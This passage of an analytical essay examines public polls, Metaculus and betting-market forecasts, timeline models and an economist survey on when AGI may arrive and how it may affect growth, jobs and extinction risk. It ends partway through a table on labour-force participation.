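Americans are more united about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, and 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Of the rest, 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% weren't sure. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, and 51% said AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

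These questions measure the direction of the change people expect but not its size. Someone who expects AI to remove 1% of jobs by 2046 and someone who expects it to remove half would both answer "fewer". In Sweden, where the question specified a *major* increase in unemployment, 59% said it would never happen. The word "major" probably explains some of this contrast, but not all of it, because the countries and other wording also differ.

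Polls about the wider economy also don't measure how large an effect people expect. In February, YouGov (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to affect the economy negatively than positively. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, 42% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive. Neither question distinguishes a mild recession from a collapse, or slightly higher wages from explosive growth. LEAP did ask the public for numerical forecasts, and the median was ordinary growth.

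### Concern and expectation

Much of what newspapers report as public expectation is concern, and one can change without the other. In both 2023 and 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Over roughly the second half of that period, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by seven percentage points.

Polls about the pace of AI also reveal little about when people expect it to transform the economy. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 can still think AI is moving too fast, perhaps because they worry about data centres or schoolwork. In October 2026, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the month before, 55% said slowing AI down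 would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Polls about human extinction measure expectations about an outcome, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll from October 2025 (reported in Android Central, 2025), 53% of Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 14% must therefore have called both likely. Both could be true, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still launch missiles, but the overlap suggests that people often answer "somewhat likely" when they mean little more than that they can imagine the outcome.

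About seven months later, Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. The polls' different questions and samples explain the apparent halving of fear much better than a real change in opinion does.

From 13 to 15 September 2026, Politico and Public First asked 2,064 US adults to rate the risk that AI would destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% said it almost certainly would, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% or so presumably didn't know.

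If "almost certainly" means at least a 90% chance, those 17% alone would put the public's average probability above 15%, close to the 18% average among AI researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey. But the pollsters asked in a week when warnings from Anthropic staff about human extinction were in the news, and respondents may have chosen "almost certainly" to express that they were very worried. People who believe AI will destroy humanity some day may also still expect the next ten years to be quite normal.

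### Whether people act on what they say

Jain's poll allows a rough check on how seriously voters take their own answers about extinction. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. About 2% thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two, or one in 14 of the people who expect extinction. Among everyone else, about one in 18 put AI in their top two. Rounding makes both ratios imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on voters' priorities.

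Some explanations are less damning than the "don't care" in Jain's title. A voter who expects extinction in 200 years may worry more about this week's rent. Others see nothing they can do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom AP interviewed for its report on the AP-NORC poll, can picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway around the clock, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

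An experiment gives stronger evidence because it varied what people read about when AI would arrive and measured the effect. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups each read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers, from software engineers to nurses, by one of three years: 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group saw no date. Everyone then estimated when their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, and rated how worried they were and how much they supported policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

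UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) states in its abstract that shorter timelines generally didn't increase concern about job loss or support for those policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the groups, reading any of the three dates did raise concern about job loss. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised that concern by itself, perhaps because readers found it more believable than the earlier dates. People may therefore have ignored the 2026 forecast because they didn't believe it. If so, the experiment can't show how they would react to a 2026 forecast they believed.

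People can support a policy in a survey without giving anything up, and even these answers barely changed. Evidence on decisions that require more of a commitment, such as saving, choosing a degree or retiring early, is scarce and would be hard to interpret. Someone who expects to lose her job to AI has a reason to save more, while someone who expects extinction or great wealth has a reason to save less. Unchanged total savings could therefore mean that nobody believes in transformative AI, or that some believers are saving more and others less.

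### What a single answer leaves out

A poll measures how many people choose an answer, not how likely they think it is. If everyone saw a 40% chance of an event and chose the answer that seemed more likely, nobody would say they expected it. Suppose the Swedes in the survey answered this way. The 28% who said machines will match humans at every job then saw a 50% to 100% chance of that, and the other 72% saw a 0% to 50% chance. The average probability could be anywhere from 14% to 64%.

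Polls that ask for a single date also don't show how much weight people give to extreme outcomes. A person who answers "20 years" may be fairly sure of it, or may give a 10% chance to next year and a 30% chance to never. The spread of dates across a sample measures how much people disagree, not how uncertain each person is.

Dreksler and colleagues' survey, although it is about AI feelings, shows how much more a better question can recover. As in the AI Impacts surveys, some respondents gave probabilities for fixed years and others gave years for fixed probabilities. They also estimated the chance that such an AI would never exist. The median answers were:

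| AI with subjective experience | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it already existed in 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| Chance by 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance it never exists | 25% | 10% |
| Year it becomes 50% likely | 2050 | 2050 |

The public and the researchers have the same middle date, but the public gave a higher chance both to "already" and to "never". Its typical forecast was therefore wider, at least on this question. Asking only for the middle date would have missed this difference.

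The question format still distorted the late tail of the forecasts. People asked for years typically gave a 90% chance by 2075, while people asked for probabilities typically gave only a 60% chance by 2100. Respondents who had to name a year couldn't answer "never", which probably made their dates too early. After Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, the medians from the two formats didn't differ significantly, so the format affected the middle of the forecast less than the tails.

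A poll about AGI could follow the same plan. It would start with an event that an outsider could check, such as the sale of a product that does any desk job as well as a typical worker at no higher cost. Respondents would give the chance that this has already happened, that it happens by 2030, 2040, 2060 and 2100, and that it never does. An online form could flag answers in which the chances fall as the dates get later. For economic effects, respondents could give the chance that average incomes double within ten years and the chance that they halve.

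Pollsters need to take extra care when asking about very unlikely outcomes, since asking for "1 in X" odds instead of percentages once changed the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. Giving each format to half the sample would at least show how large that effect is. The pollster could then average respondents' probabilities for each date and publish how many people gave AGI by 2030 a chance of, say, 10% or more.

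## Forecasting platforms, betting markets and timeline models

On Metaculus, a forecasting site that anyone can join, users answer a question about a date by drawing a probability curve across the possible dates, and the site awards points once the answer is known. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" one. The second date is almost 20 years earlier than the LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050.

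To combine the curves, the site keeps each user's latest forecast and ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, and the community forecast is a pooled distribution, the weighted average of all the curves. With 1,800 forecasters, the newest 100 forecasts hold about 70% of the weight. A fairly small group of people, whom nobody chose to be representative, can therefore move the date a long way by updating after a big product launch.

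### What counts as AGI on Metaculus

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the easier of the two questions to the site's users. The original text, which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, asks for "a single unified software system", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The system must pass four tests:

- convince judges in a text conversation that it is human, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Prize
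- score at least 90% on a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets harder tests. The system must pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, and it must score highly on exam questions across many subjects and on interview-level programming problems. It must also direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions.

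Neither question measures economic impact. An AI could pass all the weak tests and still be useless as an accountant, while one that could do most of the world's desk work might fail the harder question because it couldn't assemble the model car.

The lower quartile of the October forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month before the date on which the site displayed it. The community was therefore giving at least a one-in-four chance that the event had already happened, even though the question was still open. Some users probably think that an existing system could pass but that nobody has run the tests. This is quite plausible because the Loebner contest no longer takes place, and it means the forecast is partly about whether anyone will run them.

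### How the dates have moved

The table gives the median for each question, with the range between the lower and upper quartiles in brackets.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 to May 2030) | July 2032 (Nov 2027 to Dec 2041) |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (Oct 2028 to June 2045) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (Nov 2026 to Mar 2032) | February 2033 (Mar 2029 to June 2041) |
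| Late July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (Sept 2026 to Nov 2029) | November 2030 (Mar 2028 to Oct 2036) |

The Metaculus median for weak AGI moved from May 2027 in July 2025 to August 2028 a year later. This shift could have happened without forecasters becoming more sceptical, because the median moves later as time passes without a qualifying system. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance before 28 December 2025, 50% before May 2027 and 75% before May 2030. If no system qualifies by the December date, the first 25% is ruled out, and the new median is the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%. A straight line between the old median and upper quartile puts that date in November 2028, though it would be somewhat earlier if the curve flattens over time, as such curves usually do.

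In early 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 11 April 2028, so the forecasters may not have changed their views. The lower quartile also fits this explanation, since the same calculation puts it around the end of 2026 and Metaculus showed 11 November 2026 by June.

Between late July and late October 2026, the weak-AGI median moved almost a year earlier and the general-AI median about two years earlier, which the passing of time can't explain. During that period, OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The timing suggests that the launch caused the move, though a change in who was forecasting could have contributed.

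Some of the site's forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median wait between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weak AGI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians is only approximate, and different people answered each question, but a superintelligence could presumably pass an exam and explain how to build a model car. Forecasters might expect robot hands to delay general AI, but more likely, few of them compare their answers across questions.

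Metaculus also asks what the world will look like five years after AGI. The median forecast for world economic growth is 7.4% a year, with a 25% chance that it exceeds 11.6%. The median share of Americans in work is 40%, compared with roughly 60% now. These are much larger effects than the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected by 2030, but only 35 people answered the first question and 28 the second. The chance of human extinction within those five years is 1%, according to 168 forecasters, but they would not lose points for an answer that was too low, because no one would be alive to score it.

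### What the betting contracts pay for

Betting exchanges use money instead of points. A contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 15 cents as a 15% chance.

In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page on a crypto-wallet service that offers contracts from the US exchange Kalshi, showed a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Traders seem to have applied the same annual rate throughout, with no view on which year was more likely. If OpenAI hasn't achieved AGI by the start of 2027, the prices imply that the chance it does so during that year is (26 − 15) / (100 − 15), or 13%. If it still hasn't by the start of 2028, the implied chance also averages 13% a year over the next two years.

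The contract also pays only if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, so a rival's success wouldn't count, but a premature claim by OpenAI might. The company's reasons for announcing AGI can change even if its technology doesn't. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* describes how, until April 2026, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. A new agreement removed that link. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the GPT-6 Astra briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era" and said that he personally thought "we're there".

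It is unclear whether that counts as an announcement by OpenAI. The equivalent contract on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based exchange, accepts a statement by "an official representative of the company". A company president surely qualifies, but he said he was giving his own opinion. Three months earlier, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) had graded the contract's rules C for clarity. The rules list both official information and credible reporting as evidence but don't specify which takes precedence if they conflict. A trader in this contract has to predict what OpenAI's publicity staff will do and how any dispute will be settled.

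The contract attracted very little money. According to Struct, which tracks trading on Polymarket, 504 people had traded about $78,000 of it by June 2026, and only about $9,000 was available to trade against. A contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of that month had attracted $1.8 million, and Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. A specialist who was sure that the AGI price was wrong could have made a few thousand dollars at best by correcting it, so there was little financial incentive to research the question carefully.

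Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market that copies the Metaculus question on general AI. In April 2026, this market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, had 23 traders and a mean forecast of 2036. Metaculus forecasts from around the same time were about three years earlier, but Metaculus reports a median. A long tail of late dates pulls the mean later than the median, so the two groups may have agreed.

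### A contract that pays in ten years

Few contracts cover AI in the 2040s or a doubling of incomes. *Mantic Monday*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, observes that many of the questions worth asking are long-range, conditional or hard to settle, and that the exchanges have little reason to solve those problems while sports betting is so profitable. Even if an exchange listed such contracts, their prices would be hard to interpret.

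A prediction market might offer a contract that pays $1 in ten years if AGI exists by then. "Yes" and "no" shares together cost $1, and the exchange pays no interest. A trader can instead earn 4% a year in a safe account, where 67.6 cents grows to $1 over ten years. If she thinks AGI has a 50% chance of existing by then, a "yes" share is worth 33.8 cents to her today (0.5 × 67.6). A "no" share is worth the same, so she will buy one only if the "yes" price is above 66.2 cents. If the "yes" price is between 33.8 and 66.2 cents, she does better to leave her money in the account.

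| Trader's belief | Buys "yes" below | Buys "no" if "yes" is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.4 cents | 33.8 cents |
| 50% | 33.8 cents | 66.2 cents |
| 98% | 66.2 cents | 98.6 cents |

The first row matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose a few enthusiasts push the price to 30 cents. A sceptic who thinks the true chance is 2% can buy "no" at 70 cents and expect 98 cents back, a gain of 40%. Over ten years that is 3.4% a year, which is less than the bank pays. So she doesn't bet, the price stays at 30 cents, and anyone who reads it as a probability will think the event is 15 times as likely as she does. Fees reduce her return, so they allow an even larger gap between the price and her estimate.

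An exchange can narrow it by paying interest on open positions, as Kalshi does. A trader who expects the price to move soon can also sell before the ten years are up. Locked-up money can't explain much of the 15% price for an announcement before 2027, since that contract had less than nine months to run. Thin trading and the real possibility that someone at OpenAI would use the term are better explanations.

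The contract's value also depends on how much an extra dollar will matter when it pays out. A trader who expects AGI to make everyone rich will pay less for "yes" than her probability suggests, because the winnings will be worth less to her than the same money today. If she expects mass unemployment instead, the winnings may be worth far more, and she might buy the contract as insurance. The same price can therefore reflect quite different beliefs about AGI.

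Betting markets can't measure the risk of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a "yes" share. Even someone who is 90% sure of extinction should refuse to pay a cent for one.

One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. The chance of doom at which Caplan would break even on average still depends on what he could have earned by investing the money. It is 35% if he could have earned 2% a year after inflation, and 17% if he could have earned 4%. Caplan also risks not being repaid, since Yudkowsky has little reason to save for a date he doesn't expect to reach.

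### Building a forecast from a trend

Some forecasters assign a number to each step towards AGI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, models when an "automated coder" will arrive. An AI qualifies when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The model starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Its other main inputs are how fast that length doubles, the task length an automated coder would have to handle, whether each doubling is easier or harder than the last, how quickly computing power and research staff grow, and how much AI itself speeds up research. Because nobody knows these values, the model runs many simulations with different values, and the forecast is the spread of the resulting dates.

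*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median was later, and it moved closer by a similar amount. Both medians are the forecasters' own judgements, which the model informed but did not determine.

A much simpler calculation shows where the tails come from. In May 2026, METR estimated that Mythos could complete tasks about 3.1 hours long with an 80% success rate. The table shows when AI would manage longer tasks if that length doubles every four months or every eight.

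| Task length needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 2028 | 2030 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 2029 | 2032 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 2030 | 2034 |

Reasonable choices for two inputs give dates that span six years. For the one-year task, halving the doubling time from four months to two brings the date forward by about a year and a half, while doubling it to eight months pushes the date back by three years. A model of this kind therefore tends to have a longer tail of late dates than of early ones, unless it includes accelerating progress.

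That assumption can strongly affect a forecast. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / 0.1 = 40 months. AI could then complete tasks of any length by September 2029, and the forecast date would hardly depend on whether an automated coder must manage a month of work or a century. titotal objected to a curve of this shape in the project's 2025 model. Such simulations lose their late tail because of the curve the modeller chose, and a few years of METR data can't establish that the curve is right.

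### Multiplying ten probabilities

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a very different answer in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must all happen by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

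| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
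| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The first five rows alone multiply to 1.1%, so even guaranteed peace and sensible regulation could not raise the product above that.

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of many steps, the result is extremely sensitive to the typical probability given to each step. Ten steps at 58% each give about 0.4%, ten at 79% give about 10%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Few people can say whether a step that has never happened is 60% or 80% likely, but over ten steps that difference determines whether transformative AGI looks like a remote possibility or a serious one. Splitting a step in two also tends to lower the result, because people rarely give either half a high enough probability. In 2015 Nate Silver multiplied six hurdles at 50% each to give Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, and Trump went on to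 clear all six.

The usual reply is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress is easy, so that each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is hard, so that each has a 45% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 70% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 2.8%. But the right calculation is

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 30%

which is more than ten times higher. Almost all of it comes from the easy world, where the steps succeed together.

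Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can answer that they used conditional probabilities, which are valid to multiply. In the example, the correct conditional probabilities rise from 70% for the first step to 79% for the second, 86% for the third and about 95% by the tenth, because each success is evidence that progress is easy. The dispute is therefore about whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their later estimates enough.

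The 16% for running costs looks too low on this view. It applies only if the algorithms have already been invented and AI already learns faster than people, and such an AI could presumably help cut its own costs. But raising that step to 60% lifts the total only to 1.5%. To get past 10%, a critic has to disagree with most of the table or argue that some of the steps, such as cheap robots, aren't needed. The paper is right that few people would accept such high numbers for every row.

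Their figure still leaves out the chance that the list itself is wrong. If there is a 10% chance of that, and a better analysis would then give 20%, the total becomes

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.4%

or six times the original figure. An estimate as low as 0.4% needs extraordinary confidence in the method behind it.

### How wide the forecasts are

The distributions differ in width even more than their medians would suggest.

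| Forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Sept 2026 | Sept 2027 | Nov 2029 | 3 years |
| Metaculus, general AI | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 | 8½ years |
| LEAP experts, AGI if it comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 26 years |

Kalshi's April prices implied a probability above 25% by the end of 2027 and still below 50% by the end of 2029. Kalshi had no contract for a later date, so its prices don't show how the rest of the probability is distributed.

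When the weak-AGI question opened in 2020, its background text cited a survey whose middle half ran from 2040 to well past 2100, and said it would be nice to narrow such ranges considerably. Forecasters have since done so. For general AI, the middle half has shrunk from 14 years to 8½ since August 2025 alone. Some narrowing makes sense as an event gets closer, but the median also moved by about two years in three months, which is a lot if the forecast is becoming more precise.

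The middle 50% ranges for general AI on Metaculus and AGI on LEAP don't overlap, partly because LEAP's definition is harder to meet. The forecasts also differ on the chance of a very late arrival. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1.4% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. LEAP's median expert sees a 20% chance that the panel won't agree by 2100 that AGI exists.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead give transformative AI a 0.4% chance of arriving by a date when Metaculus forecasters think general AI is more than 75% likely to exist. Their definition requires AI to do nearly every paid job cheaply, including jobs that need robots. Both estimates could therefore be right, but only if most of the work of building such AI remains after a system passes the Metaculus tests.

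## How economists expect AI to change growth

Thirty-five volunteers on Metaculus expect the world economy to grow by 7.4% a year after AGI. Karger and colleagues asked 560 people, 69 of them economists, similar questions about the US economy in a survey that took an average of eight hours to complete. The median economist expects growth of 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. That is one percentage point higher than the economists' overall forecast, but lower than the 4.1% US average between 1951 and 1973.

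### Who took part

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists, AI company staff and policy researchers to take an eight-hour survey at $100 an hour, and only 147 (3%) finished it. The team then removed 26 who did not meet its criteria, which left 69 economists and 52 "AI experts", of whom 27 work in industry and 25 in policy research. Participation was much higher among superforecasters (38 of the 54 invited) and members of the public (401 of 1,395).

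The Forecasting Research Institute's summary calls the economists "leading", which somewhat overstates their prominence. The team invited Nobel laureates and other well-known economists, but only two of them are in the final sample. Another 24 participants study the economics of AI, and 43 study growth and technological change. The participants were also younger and more likely to be European than the people invited. Only 26% had more than 20 years' experience, compared with 57% of those invited.

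To correct for this, Karger and colleagues gave more weight to experienced and North American economists. At one point they describe the effect as minimal, but it lowered the median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress from 4.0% to 3.5%. The forecast that doesn't assume rapid progress is 2.5% with or without weighting, so weighting removed a third of the apparent gain from rapid AI progress. The most heavily weighted economist counted 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted. Weighting also can't correct for whatever led only 3% of people to agree to take part.

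### Growth with and without rapid AI

Respondents gave probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory. Each probability was the chance that a panel of experts would choose that scenario most often in 2030. This avoids the flaw in LEAP's first version of the question, which asked for each scenario's share of the panel's votes.

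| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The groups' forecasts are surprisingly close, but individual forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

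The next table shows each group's median growth forecast, with its median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

| Annual US growth | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2 to 4.4) | 3.7% (2.2 to 6.5) | 3.0% (1.2 to 5.3) | 5.3% (2.3 to 9.3) |
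| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 3.7% (2.0 to 6.0) | 2.5% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.0% (1.0 to 7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% (1.0 to 3.9) | 3.5% (2.0 to 6.0) | 3.0% (1.0 to 5.0) | 4.5% (2.5 to 7.1) |

Even the AI experts' 90th percentile for annual growth in the late 2040s, 9.3%, is less than a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth. But an extra percentage point of growth each year compounds. The economists' forecasts imply that the US economy would be 25% larger in 2050 if rapid AI progress is assumed than if it isn't, which is roughly how much the economy has grown since 2016.

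To explain their low forecasts, economists pointed to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to shortages of power, chips and data centres. Many expected trade wars, an ageing population and lower immigration to offset part of the gain. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles.

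The survey's growth forecasts leave out the 2030s, when very capable AI would presumably be spreading through the economy. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first forecast covers 2025 to 2029 and the second starts 14 years after the scenarios' date. One economist pointed out that growth in the late 2040s would be much lower if the boom came just before then and had already ended. A forecast of 3.5% for that period therefore doesn't rule out a decade of extraordinary growth between the two forecasts.

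The answers about household income suggest that few economists had such a decade in mind. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the typical American household to earn $100,000 in 2050, after inflation, up 24% from $80,610 in 2023. AI experts forecast faster growth but a lower household income, $95,000. These forecasts would fit a boom that made the country several times richer only if ordinary households got almost none of the gains.

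### Official forecasts and other economists

Growth of 2.5% is barely above the recent average of 2.4%, but it is higher than most forecasters expect. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for 2025 to 2029. Eight of them, including those of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters, lie between 1.9% and 2.1%. The White House budget office forecasts 2.8%.

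The researchers found only two outside growth forecasts for the late 2040s, 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists' forecast of 2.5% is about a percentage point higher, so they aren't assuming that AI will have no effect. But their median forecast is already 2.0% in the slow scenario, so AI progress probably explains only about half of the gap.

The economists also expect a smaller workforce than the CBO does. They expect 58.3% of people aged 16 and over to have a job or be looking for one in 2050. The CBO projects about 62%, close to today's rate, as Karger and colleagues note in their summary. The difference is roughly 10 million people. Most of that gap would remain even if AI progress were slow, because the economists expect 59.2% in that case.

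These official forecasts provide almost no information about extreme outcomes. The comparison takes one central figure from each forecaster. Some publish more, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its panel how likely growth is to fall within various ranges, but only for the next few years. The Federal Reserve bases the ranges around its forecasts on past errors, so they can't account for an event with no precedent. Deloitte's upside and downside cases are more informative, but its forecast ends in 2030.

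Estimates of AI's effect on productivity also vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, about 0.07 percentage points a year, is one of the lowest that Karger and colleagues cite. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. By comparison, the surveyed economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s is 1.5 points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress.

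The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls eminent American economists, a group that mostly declined to take the longer survey. In 2025 it asked them whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. The question contained no number, so economists who expect AI to add half a percentage point to growth and those who expect it to add 20 could both agree. An answer of "uncertain" is even harder to interpret, since it might mean "probably not" or "possibly enormous".

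### The chance of extreme growth

The medians in the growth table don't show the most extreme forecasts, but the pooled distributions partly reflect them. The table shows the share of each group's pooled distribution above 10% growth and the share below zero. The paper gives these shares only as chart labels, so matching them to the scenarios requires some inference, but the matches are consistent with most of the paper's discussion of them.

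| Share of the pooled forecast | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, above 10% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| AI experts, above 10% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 1.4% | 10.4% |
| Superforecasters, above 10% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Public, above 10% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Economists, below 0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| AI experts, below 0% | 3.8% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
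| Superforecasters, below 0% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| Public, below 0% | 4.2% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 1.7% |

Economists think the economy is eight times as likely to be smaller at the end of the late 2040s than at the start, which counts as growth below zero, as it is to have growth above 10%. If AI progress is rapid, they think the two outcomes are about equally likely. They are also less certain about growth overall in that case, with the standard deviation of their pooled forecast for the same five years rising from 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

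A minority of economists accounts for most of the probability given to growth above 10% in the rapid scenario. An economist who gave the median answers for that scenario (1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%), and whose uncertainty followed a bell curve, would put the chance of such growth at 1% or less. The pooled figure is 5%, so some economists must think it far more likely.

The published distributions probably give too little weight to extreme outcomes. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median growth forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s under rapid progress, which means each of them saw at least an even chance of growth that fast. The pooled probability should therefore be about 12.5% even if everyone else gave such growth no chance, but the chart shows 10.4%.

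The unconditional figures have a similar problem, because some are lower than the forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario imply. AI experts gave rapid progress a 16% chance and, if it happened, gave growth above 10% a 10.4% chance. Together these imply at least a 1.7% chance of such growth overall, before counting the other two scenarios, but the experts' unconditional figure is 1.4%. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives at least 0.7%, but the chart shows 0.4%. For 2025 to 2029, all four groups' unconditional figures are too low in this way. Multiplying averages is only approximate, but economists who think rapid progress is more likely also tend to forecast slightly higher growth, which should make the gap larger.

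The likely cause is the bell curve that Karger and colleagues fitted to each person's answers, because a symmetrical curve leaves out most of the small probability that a person gives to a boom.

The pool's 10% cap also hides how far the upper tail extends. Karger and colleagues write that some experts' forecasts were well above it. They also write that the 90th percentile of the AI experts' pool reaches the cap in both periods, but that can't be right for 2025 to 2029 if only 3.5% of the pool lies above 10%.

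The economists gave a 0.9% chance to growth above 10% in the late 2040s, so, taken at face value, their chance of 30% growth is below 0.9%. The tails are too unreliable to put much trust in that figure. It would have been better to ask the economists directly for the chance of growth above 10%, 20% and 30%.

### Work, wages and wealth

Respondents thought it more likely that huge numbers of people would leave work than that growth would be very fast. The next table shows the pooled probability that fewer than 45% of people aged 16 and over have a job or are looking for one. At the current population, a fall to 45% would mean about 46 million fewer workers and jobseekers than today.

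| Chance of participation below 45% | 2030 | 2030, if rapid | 2050 | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
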